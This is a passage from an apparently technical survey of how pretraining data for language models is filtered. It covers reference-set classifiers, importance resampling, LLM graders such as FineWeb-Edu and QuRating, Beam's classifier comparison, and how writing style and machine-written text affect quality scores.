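Li and colleagues then tried questions and answers as the reference set, instead of the edited prose GPT-3's developers had chosen. Half of their 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses, and half from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations. For the ELI5 half, Li and colleagues paired each question with its top-voted answer and kept only threads with at least three comments and a best answer scoring five or more.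 *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these positives are mostly instructions, questions and answers on a broad range of topics, rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose.

They compared reference sets with models of seven billion parameters, keeping the top 10% of documents each time:

| Reference set | Average score | MMLU |
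|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with the same learning rate. If the comparison is fair, all three conventional reference sets did worse than using no classifier. So the gain in *DataComp-LM* depends heavily on the question-and-answer examples and doesn't show that classifier filtering works in general.

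The scores in the MMLU column are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are a weak basis for ranking these filters. The classifier's advantage was much clearer at a higher learning rate, where it raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3 and the average score from 39.7 to 44.1.

A smaller choice, counting pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, added a point to the average score. Li and colleagues also deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from Wikipedia articles before training a classifier on them, because at least one of the two appears in 90% of articles and the classifier could easily have used them to identify Wikipedia text. They used negative examples from a strict extractor that removes most boilerplate. They suspect this helped, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise menus and copyright notices instead of the main text.

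The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues combined it with code and mathematics data and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 63.7 on MMLU. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model of its size with public training data, scored 57.1, and Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 66.2.

Adding a mixture of curated sources (Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code and Stack Exchange posts) to three weaker web datasets raised the average score of models trained on them by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but adding it to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score by 1.2 points. Li and colleagues also tried filtering some of these sources with the same classifier before adding them, but this did not help either. OpenAI, by contrast, had treated such sources as better than filtered web text.

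Filters that agreed more with people did not always produce better models. Sixteen AI students and professors labelled 499 documents as good or bad for training, with three people judging each document. Li and colleagues compared each filter's scores with the majority verdict, using a measure on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. AskLLM reached about 82%, and the best and worst fastText classifiers both reached about 73%, but AskLLM's selection produced a weaker model than several of the fastText selections. The annotators agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so their verdicts are a noisy standard. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the classifier works by imitating human judgments of quality.

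A classifier trained on the OpenHermes and ELI5 examples can also select text in other languages. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, kept the English reference set but replaced fastText with an embedding that places sentences with similar meanings close together whatever their language. They used the classifier to filter French, German and Chinese web text, and training on the filtered text improved 1.3-billion-parameter models by 2 to 4% in those languages. The classifier had no French, German or Chinese examples, so at least part of what it learned from the English ones does not depend on particular English words.

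### What the score ranks by

It is natural to assume that the top-scoring pages are the ones most typical of the reference set. A short derivation shows otherwise.

Let *p*ref(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the reference set and *p*web(*x*) its probability in the web pool. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each. Among all training examples identical to *x*, the expected share from the reference set is

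*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)).

This score also minimises the classifier's average loss, so an ideal classifier would output it. Dividing the top and bottom by *p*web(*x*) gives *s* = *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *p*ref(*x*)/*p*web(*x*) is the likelihood ratio. The score rises whenever *r* rises, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by *r*.

Suppose document A has probability 0.010 in both the reference set and the web pool, so its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5. Document B has probability 0.004 in the reference set and 0.0005 in the pool, so its ratio is 8 and its score is 0.89. A is two and a half times as probable as B in the reference set, but it scores lower because it is also common on the web.

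The formula shows why random web text works as a negative sample even though some of it is good. Suppose 5% of the pool has the same distribution as the reference set. The ratio then can't exceed 20 and the score can't exceed about 0.95, but the documents rank in the same order as if the developer had first removed that 5% from the negatives.

The choice of negatives changes what the classifier measures. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes taking negatives from documents that an earlier classifier scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles, instead of sampling them at random. The denominator of the ratio is then the probability of a document among fairly good web pages. As a result, the classifier gives less weight to traits that separate the reference set from spam and more to traits that separate it from ordinary competent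 prose.

Real classifiers only approximate the ratio. Logistic regression assumes that ln *r* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so it misses any difference that the embedding doesn't record or a weighted sum can't express. It will also use irrelevant differences. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of reasoning examples written with the help of GPT models, as the reference set, the classifier gave higher scores to short documents because OpenOrca's are shorter than web pages. Selecting OpenOrca examples by length did not remove this bias, but matching the length of the negatives did. Similarly, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score under a classifier meant to detect educational value.

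### Resampling instead of a cut-off

If the aim is to obtain more text like the reference set, importance sampling, a method from statistics, is more direct. It uses the same ratio as a weight, selecting documents at random with probability proportional to *r* rather than keeping every document above a cut-off.

To see the difference, treat A and B as kinds of page and add a third, C, that is as common as B in the reference set but ten times rarer on the web. The table follows them through a pool of a million pages, with a cut-off at a ratio of 5:

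| Kind | Share of reference set | Pages in the pool | Ratio | Kept by the cut-off | Pages × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| B | 0.4% | 500 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| C | 0.4% | 50 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |

The last column gives the relative numbers of pages that importance sampling is meant to select, which match the reference set's proportions of 10 to 4 to 4. The cut-off removes all the A pages and leaves ten times as many B pages as C pages, although the reference set contains equal numbers of B and C.

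*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) made this practical for large text collections with a method called DSIR. It assigns every word and pair of adjacent words to one of 10,000 buckets and counts how often each bucket occurs in the reference set and in the pool. For each word and pair in a document, DSIR divides the bucket's frequency in the reference set by its frequency in the pool and takes the log. The sum of these logs is the document's log weight. DSIR then adds random noise to each log weight and keeps the documents with the highest totals, which is equivalent to weighted sampling without repeats. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took 4.5 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

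Summing the log ratios over words biases selection towards short documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the ratios are negative on average for text from the pool, so a typical document's weight falls as it gets longer. Using the mean instead of the sum reduces this bias.

Xie and colleagues objected to GPT-3's approach because a classifier with a noisy threshold offers no guarantee about the distribution of the selected text. Their first experiment only partly supports this objection. They continued training RoBERTa, an older language model, on text selected for each of eight classification tasks. The average score was 83.8 with their method, DSIR, and 82.9 with GPT-3's noisy threshold, but 83.7 with a classifier that took the top-scoring documents. In a second experiment, they trained a new model from scratch, using Wikipedia and books as the reference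 set. DSIR beat both random selection and GPT-3's method by 2 to 2.5 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Xie and colleagues note that the Pile's web pages had already been filtered by a classifier of the same type, which may have left little for GPT-3's method to improve.

CRISP, a method from Apple, matches topics instead of words. In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) grouped a web pool of over 30 trillion tokens into clusters by embedding, using about 260,000 clusters in their main experiments. They then measured what share of the reference set fell into each cluster. During training, CRISP picks clusters in proportion to those shares and draws a random web passage from each cluster it picks. This matches the reference set exactly if web and reference passages in the same cluster are interchangeable.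 That is a strong assumption when clusters are coarse, because an encyclopedia entry and a sales page about the same drug could fall into the same cluster.

Grangier and colleagues compared CRISP with a classifier in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. They used medical articles, programming questions and Wikipedia as reference sets and tested each model on held-out text from the same source. Models pretrained on the two selections sometimes had similar perplexity, but after further training on the reference text, the CRISP models had lower perplexity in all three cases. CRISP also did better on multiple-choice tests when the reference set consisted of practice questions from the same test. In all these experiments, the reference set was a sample of the target task. Developers of general-purpose models usually have no such sample, so they use a reference set to represent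 a broader range of tasks.

### Better benchmark scores, worse loss on the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested that more common situation. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets and keeping various fractions of the data, then trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its loss on the reference set.

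Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, perhaps because the selection became too specialised. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, loss on that set should have fallen as accuracy rose, but it fell at first and then rose again. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich documents, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The two measures improved together only when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself.

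The likelihood ratio explains how this can happen. A model that perfectly reproduced its training data would have a loss on the reference set equal to

*H*(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered).

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference set, which does not depend on the filter. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered text is from the reference set, and it becomes very large if the filtered text lacks something common in the reference set. A strict cut-off creates such gaps. In the example above, pages of kind A make up 1% of the reference set but none of the filtered data. Raising the cut-off excludes more of the reference set's own typical content.

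Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as implicitly filtering the reference set. They write the distribution of the filtered text as *w*(*x*) *p*ref(*x*), where the weight *w*(*x*) is zero below the cut-off and proportional to 1/*r*(*x*) above it. The filtered text is therefore the reference set without its most web-like part, and with the rest reweighted towards the web, which is why B outnumbers C in the table.

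They checked this by splitting KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group fell steadily, while loss on the bottom group rose sharply. Averaging the ten groups gives the fall and rise seen for the whole set. The higher-scoring groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. They also further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either all of KnowledgePile or its top tenth, with the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy.

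A direct comparison with CRISP fits this account. With OpenOrca as the reference set, CRISP produced a lower loss on OpenOrca but a lower benchmark score than the classifier. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, CRISP matched the set more closely and also produced higher accuracy. This reconciles the result with those of Grangier and colleagues, since matching the reference set closely works better when the set is a sample of the target task, while the classifier's selective match can work better when the set is only a proxy.

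### Training on the reference set itself

Developers often use filtering to make up for a shortage of good text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether it still helps when there is enough. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pool, which gave them a new reference set large enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier to separate this set from the pool and kept the top 1% of documents. A model trained on the new reference set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the second selection under the same conditions scored 53.8%.

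The gain of 3.7 points shows that a reference set can be more useful for choosing text than as training text. It does not show that filtered web pages are better training text than a large, carefully edited collection, because the reference set in this experiment was itself a fifth of the web pool. The two selections also differ in strictness, and the earlier experiments found that stricter filters tend to raise accuracy. A top 1% chosen directly with OpenOrca would be the natural comparison for measuring how much the second round contributed.

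### Whether the score measures quality

If the score measured quality in a general sense, one might expect text with high scores to be better training material for many purposes. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a formal test of this, called data-conditioning. A "clean" dataset passes if a model trained on it predicts "dirty" text at least as well as a model trained for equally long on the dirty text itself:

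*L*(θclean, dirty) ≤ *L*(θdirty, dirty),

where θ denotes the trained model and *L* its loss. With perfect training no dataset could do better than a tie, because the best way to predict any kind of text is to train on it. Real training is imperfect, so clean examples can sometimes teach the shared patterns faster.

The researchers first damaged the data in a controlled way, by shuffling the tokens in some share of the documents. Models trained on a less shuffled dataset were mostly better at predicting a more shuffled one than models trained on the more shuffled dataset itself, so the test can detect an obvious difference in quality. The dataset with no shuffling was an exception.

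Nait Saada and colleagues then repeated the test with datasets ranked by a classifier that used OpenOrca as its reference set, and no such order appeared. When they divided the pool into separate score bands, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than models trained on that top 5%, and the same was true for the bottom 30%. They suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

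A filter can fail this demanding test and still be useful, since a developer who wants a model to answer science questions has little reason to care how well it predicts spam. But the failure is evidence against treating the score as a universal scale on which 0.9 is better text than 0.6. The score measures how closely a document resembles one chosen collection and how much it differs from the rest of the web, so changing the collection changes the ranking. No reference set that Nait Saada and colleagues tried was best on every benchmark, although OpenHermes with ELI5 was a good choice overall.

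Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the method is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, not for finding a small "golden" subset. Their results only partly support this. If the gains came only from removing bad text, accuracy should level off once that text was gone, but with most reference sets it kept rising as the filter became very strict. The top-scoring groups were also close to ARC-Easy, which suggests that stricter filters move the training data towards the subject matter and style of the test.

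These findings may not generalise to larger models. Most of the experiments used 350-million-parameter models trained on about 8 billion tokens, and relied on ARC-Easy because models that small can beat guessing on it. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark gains persist at seven billion parameters, but their results do not establish whether loss on the reference set still rises. A larger model may have enough capacity to predict the neglected part of the reference set from fewer examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested how data-conditioning changes with scale, using models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but only for the shuffled text. In those tests, clean data helped on a narrower range of datasets as training grew longer. It is unknown whether the middle score bands would keep their advantage over the top 5% in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

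## Language models as graders of educational value and quality

A developer can describe good text in words instead of collecting examples of it. The description, called a rubric, goes into a prompt, and a large language model, the grader, rates documents against it. Grading a whole web pool takes too much compute, so most developers have the grader rate a sample and then train a small quality classifier to predict its ratings, which is called distillation. The classifier then scores the rest of the pool.

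A rating depends on the page itself, while a label from a reference set depends on where the page came from. But the rating also depends on how the rubric is worded and how the grader applies it.

Grading a pool of 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations per token, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ in total, nearly two thirds of the compute used to train Beam. A classifier with 110 million parameters takes about 640 times less.

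### FineWeb-Edu

The best-known public example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues selected from their 15-trillion-token FineWeb dataset. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used the technique on unpublished data. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 random pages from one crawl for their value in teaching, from 0 to 5. Their prompt builds the score one point at a time:

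1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertising.
2. It covers matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It is coherent, suitable for educational use, and introduces concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with a clear and consistent style, and is not too advanced for grade school.
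5. It is outstanding material for teaching young pupils, with detailed reasoning and nothing off topic.

The grader writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total score. This additive format worked best of those the team tried. They aimed the rubric at young pupils to stop the grader from favouring highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

The classifier is a linear regression on top of an existing embedding model, whose parameters stayed fixed. The team trained it on 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. They rounded its output to a whole number, so a page with a predicted score of 2.6 passes a threshold of 3. At that threshold, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pages that the grader had also rated 3 or more) and recall (the share of pages rated 3 or more that the classifier accepts).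 If precision and recall were equal, the grader would have rated about 18% of the accepted pages below 3. The team treated the grader's ratings as correct, so the F1 score measures only how well the classifier imitates the grader. The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so the score of a long page may reflect only its opening.

A threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb, reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%, which is about four times as much text.

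Penedo and colleagues tested the selection with 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 33 to 37%, and ARC, the science test that includes ARC-Easy, rose from 46 to 57%. OpenBookQA, another science test, also improved. The average over eight benchmarks rose by only about 2%. The gains on MMLU and ARC are enough to account for that, so the other six benchmarks must have improved little, if at all, on average. The team chose the threshold of 3 to balance performance on knowledge and reasoning tests against performance on tests such as HellaSwag.

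A later experiment found even narrower gains. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to three web datasets and trained models of 270 million, one billion and four billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. On average, ARC scores rose by 11% relative to models trained on unfiltered text, while scores on the other seven benchmarks, including MMLU, changed by about 1% or less. They attribute the difference from the original result to their different models and training length. They may also have used a different version of MMLU, since the paper they cite for it introduces one rewritten to avoid contamination. One of the datasets, C4, has only 173 billion tokens, so unless they repeated documents, selecting 172 billion would remove almost nothing and shrink the average changes.

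Penedo and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted text from many sources. These are some of the perplexities:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Source code | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia, sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
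| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The filtered model was better at scientific papers, although the rubric was meant for young pupils. The rubric's wording may explain this, because only the fourth and fifth points penalise advanced material. The third point, which is enough for a page to pass, explicitly allows concepts too complex for grade school. The Wikipedia rows show that the filter also selects by subject, because the results for articles on mathematics and sport moved in opposite directions even though the articles share a house style. In a comparison of topics, the share of pages on education, history and politics grew, while the share on business, entertainment and travel shrank.

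### Comparing documents in pairs

Judging which of two pages is better can be easier than deciding whether a page deserves a 3 or a 4. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of documents. In a small check, they ranked ten documents by writing style and measured how well the model's ranking matched theirs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it rated documents from 1 to 10.

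They used four criteria, each with its own question:

- **Writing style:** which text is more polished and beautiful?
- **Facts and trivia:** which text contains more of them, with preference for obscure facts over common knowledge?
- **Educational value:** which text has more, for example clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers?
- **Required expertise:** which text takes more prior knowledge to understand?

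For each criterion, the grader compared 250,000 pairs of extracts, each up to 512 tokens long. The team presented every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an extract in a particular position, and averaged several answers to get the grader's confidence that one extract ranked above the other.

Scoring a web pool requires one number per document instead of a verdict per pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, provides the link. If documents A and B have scores *s*A and *s*B, the probability that the grader prefers B is

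*P*(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*s*B − *s*A))).

Equal scores give text B a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, called a QuRater, to score texts so that these probabilities matched the grader's confidence as closely as possible. The trained QuRater scores one document at a time, and in over 93% of new pairs, the grader preferred the text with the higher score.

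Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every document would change nothing. A pairwise score therefore has no natural threshold like "3 out of 5", and the developer has to decide how much text to keep. Wettig and colleagues scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and sampled documents with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*τ*), where *τ* is a setting called the temperature. At *τ* = 2, a document one standard deviation above the average is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. As *τ* approaches zero, the method takes only the top-rated documents.

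They rated 260 billion tokens, which took about 520 H100 hours, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on selections of 30 billion. Average scores on ten tasks were:

| Criterion | Top-rated documents | Sampled, *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |

A random selection scored 44.9, and a random selection with 50% more tokens scored 46.8. Filtering by educational value therefore raised the score about as much as training on 50% more random text. The 1.8-point gain is within the range that Magnusson and colleagues saw between random seeds at one billion parameters, but the sampled selection beat random text on all ten tasks, which would rarely happen by chance.

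Sampling for writing style gave a slightly lower perplexity on held-out text than any other single criterion, but almost no gain on the tasks. Under every criterion, taking only the top-rated documents raised perplexity from 8.96 for random text to between 10.5 and 11.5, and made the model worse than random selection on at least one task, because top-rated documents do not cover enough of the pool's variety. On all three commonsense tests, including HellaSwag, models trained on text with low ratings for facts or expertise did better than models trained on text with high ratings.

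GPT-3.5-turbo also gave high ratings to some pages that were about schools and universities but taught nothing. It sometimes rated pages highly because they used the vocabulary of education, as a page announcing a college's term dates does. This error is relevant to every educational filter. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger grader might fix it.

### Variations on the method

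Ask-LLM scores documents with the grader directly, without the small classifier. It prompts the grader to judge whether a document would be useful for training a language model, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. The score is fine-grained and takes a single pass over the document, but the grader has to process the whole pool, and Ask-LLM's selection still performed worse than fastText's in the tests by Li and colleagues.

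Nvidia built its Nemotron-CC dataset using three classifiers. Two were trained on educational ratings, one on Mixtral's and the other on Nemotron-4's, and the third is DCLM's fastText classifier. The pipeline ranks the documents by each classifier's score, divides each ranking into 20 equal groups, and assigns each document the best group it reaches in any ranking. A useful page can therefore survive a low score from one classifier, but a poor page can also survive if any one classifier scores it too high.

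In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of texts on six aspects of educational value: overall educational level, suitability for primary pupils, suitability for secondary pupils, factual accuracy, engagement, and pedagogical structure. They read off the probabilities the grader gave to "A" and "B" instead of sampling many answers for each pair, which cut the number of calls by a factor of 20. Their best scorer, with four billion parameters, matched the grader's preference in 91.7% of new pairs. With a smaller scorer, doubling the number of comparisons from 200,000 brought almost no improvement.

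They applied the scorer to 322 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, so every document had already passed one educational filter. None of the six scores correlated above 0.33 with the FineWeb-Edu score, and engagement correlated at only 0.04. These low correlations suggest that the new criteria measure something different, although removing low-scoring documents also usually weakens correlations.

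Garrod and colleagues then kept the 16% of documents that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure, and used them for the web portion of a training set. One-billion-parameter models trained on this set averaged 39.0% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for FineWeb-Edu. A selection they had made by accident, with a stricter cut-off for structure, reached 39.6%. Scores improved most on ARC and HellaSwag and hardly changed on MMLU. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

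Busa-Fekete and colleagues replaced the small classifier with clustering. Their method embeds the documents and arranges them in a tree of nested clusters. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates 100 random passages from a cluster. The method keeps the whole cluster if the average rating is high and discards it if the average is low. If the average is in between, the method splits the cluster into its subclusters and repeats the procedure on each, so it uses the grader mainly where good and bad text are mixed.

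The method guarantees that, with probability 1 − *δ*, the true average quality of the kept text is below the cut-off by at most √(ln(1.3*K*/*δ*)/*N*), where *K* is the final number of clusters and *N* is the number of passages the grader rates in each. With 100 ratings per cluster, 1,000 clusters and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the cut-off of 0.2 used with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. In practice, the team relied on narrower Bayesian intervals.

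They tested the method with the FineWeb-Edu prompt and with a general one of their own, which asked for varied text that would teach language, common sense and broad knowledge. The table gives the average change in each benchmark relative to no filtering, in percent, across all datasets and model sizes:

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Tree, educational prompt | Tree, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
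| ARC | +11.0 | +14.0 | +10.3 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.1 | +7.5 | +10.7 |
| MMLU | −0.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| PIQA | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| SIQA | −0.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 |

Comparing the two right-hand columns is more informative because they differ only in the prompt. The educational prompt did better on ARC and MMLU, and the general one did better on everything else. The first two columns differ in both method and grader, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that comparison inconclusive. It is unclear how much grading the tree saves. They report that the grader rated less than 10% of passages, but rating a tenth of their version of FineWeb would take around 600 million ratings, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu.

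### Beam's comparison of classifiers

Reflection needed a classifier that could rank pages reliably across the whole quality range, because Beam's training set repeats text according to its quality tier. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company first tried the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, was dissatisfied with them, and trained its own. A strong language model judged whether each of several hundred thousand pages was worth keeping. Reflection chose these pages to stay close to the natural mix of the web, but included extra pages in rare formats and with middling or high scores from an older classifier. It then trained a small classifier on the judgments, along with a fastText version for comparison.

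Two of the tests below use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good document scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Calculating it doesn't require a score threshold. Suppose two good pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad pages score 0.6 and 0.2. The good page scores higher in three of the four pairs of one good and one bad page, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

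| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, main classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages, AUC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Hand-picked pages, AUC | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages, correlation | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier did hardly better than guessing on the hand-picked pages, but Reflection defined what counted as good in all three tests. The same judge labelled the training data and the ordinary web pages used for testing, so the 0.95 result mainly shows that a classifier trained on the judge's labels learned to reproduce them. For the hand-picked test, Reflection deliberately chose difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. A classifier trained to find lessons for schoolchildren would correctly give such pages low scores under its own rubric.

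Comparing the columns also helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the model. DCLM's classifier and Reflection's fastText version are the same kind of model with different training labels. On ordinary web pages, the new labels raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.85, and the better model raised it to 0.95. On the hand-picked pages, the better model contributed more than the labels did.

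A training experiment gives stronger evidence because its outcome does not depend on the judge's labels. Reflection used each classifier to sort the same English web text into tiers, then trained models of increasing size with the same repeat schedule. Its own classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's, a difference far too large to be noise. Reflection measured this by loss on its own web validation text, not by benchmark scores.

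Li and colleagues found that the filter closest to human judgement did not produce the best model. Reflection allowed for the same possibility by making the training experiment its main test, but its classifiers ranked in the same order there as they did on agreement with the grader. How well a grader's judgement predicts training value can evidently depend on the rubric.

### Content and style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tests whether educational scores measure only what a page teaches or also reflect its style. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large language model, rewrote 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two educational classifiers from Nemotron-CC then scored both versions of each page.

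| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron-4 ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. An average rise of 0.3 or 0.4 points matters only if it carries pages over the threshold. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, about 6 or 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to 3 or more (the paper gives both figures), compared with about 7% with Mixtral's ratings and 5% with Nemotron-4's. FineWeb-Edu's threshold normally keeps about 9% of tokens. At a stricter threshold of 4, its classifier still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages, more than the other two, although its mean score had changed least.

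In a second test, on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject categories, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every category. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above, or close to, the median of the originals. Scores still differed widely between subjects, and science was among the highest-scoring. Subject and presentation therefore both affect the score, which agrees with the uneven results on Wikipedia articles in Penedo and colleagues' perplexity tests.

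The rubric justifies some of the increase. It gives points for coherence and organisation and treats advertising as a flaw, so a jumbled page rewritten as an orderly article deserves a higher rating even if the facts are the same. Rewriting may also have fitted more of the main information into the classifier's 512 tokens, if the new version was shorter or put that information first. A second set of rewrites in another clear style, such as a news report or a conversational explanation, would help to show how much of the gain is specific to Wikipedia's style.

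The grader may be too generous. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. A gap that large would move many pages across a threshold. But the researchers drew the sample from pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting and balanced it across the range of grader scores, whereas most web pages score low. The 0.77-point gap therefore applies to difficult cases, not to the web as a whole. It still suggests that part of the problem begins with the ratings rather than with the small classifier that imitates them.

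The finding also matters for security, because anyone who wants a page to enter a training set could have a language model rewrite it first.

### Machine-written text

A language model wrote all the altered pages in the Wikipedia-style experiment, so their higher scores might partly reflect a preference for machine-written prose. The experiment cannot separate this from a preference for encyclopedic style. Two other studies compare human and machine-written text under quality filters, but neither holds subject, information and style constant, so the evidence for a general preference for machine-written text is weak.

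Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found no such preference on educational value. They collected more than a million YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before machine-written comments were common, and had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. Because single comments are short, they joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, then applied a sequence of filters modelled on those of *GneissWeb* and Nvidia. Human and machine-written documents had similar educational scores, but both were near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room for a difference to appear.

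A classifier of general document quality did separate them. Text from models given no guidance on what to discuss was concentrated in the medium tier, while human text was spread more widely. A filter that removes only the lowest tier would therefore tend to favour these machine-written documents, but one that keeps only the highest tier might not. Across the filters as a whole, human comments survived about as often as comments from a mixture of models told which themes to cover, and more often than the other machine-written comments.

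*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The paper reports that a separate rating model, Propella-1, rated SYNTH higher for educational value than several web datasets and a collection of Wikipedia articles. SYNTH differs from ordinary web pages in subject as well as authorship, because its source material was encyclopedic. The Wikipedia comparison is closer, but SYNTH consists largely of questions with explained answers, a format that educational rubrics reward whether a person or a model wrote it.

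The higher marks may also be deserved. In its developers' tests, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than models trained on Wikipedia articles or educational PDFs, even after those models received extra training in answering questions.

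## Influence: scoring a document by what it does to the model

Perplexity and quality ratings describe a document, but a developer still has to train models to find out whether high-scoring documents are useful. An influence score estimates that usefulness directly, as the amount the finished model's loss would change if the developer had treated the document differently in training. The loss is usually averaged over a target set, a small collection of held-out examples of something the model should do well, such as answering questions about a passage.

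### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Treating a document differently can mean several things. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three:

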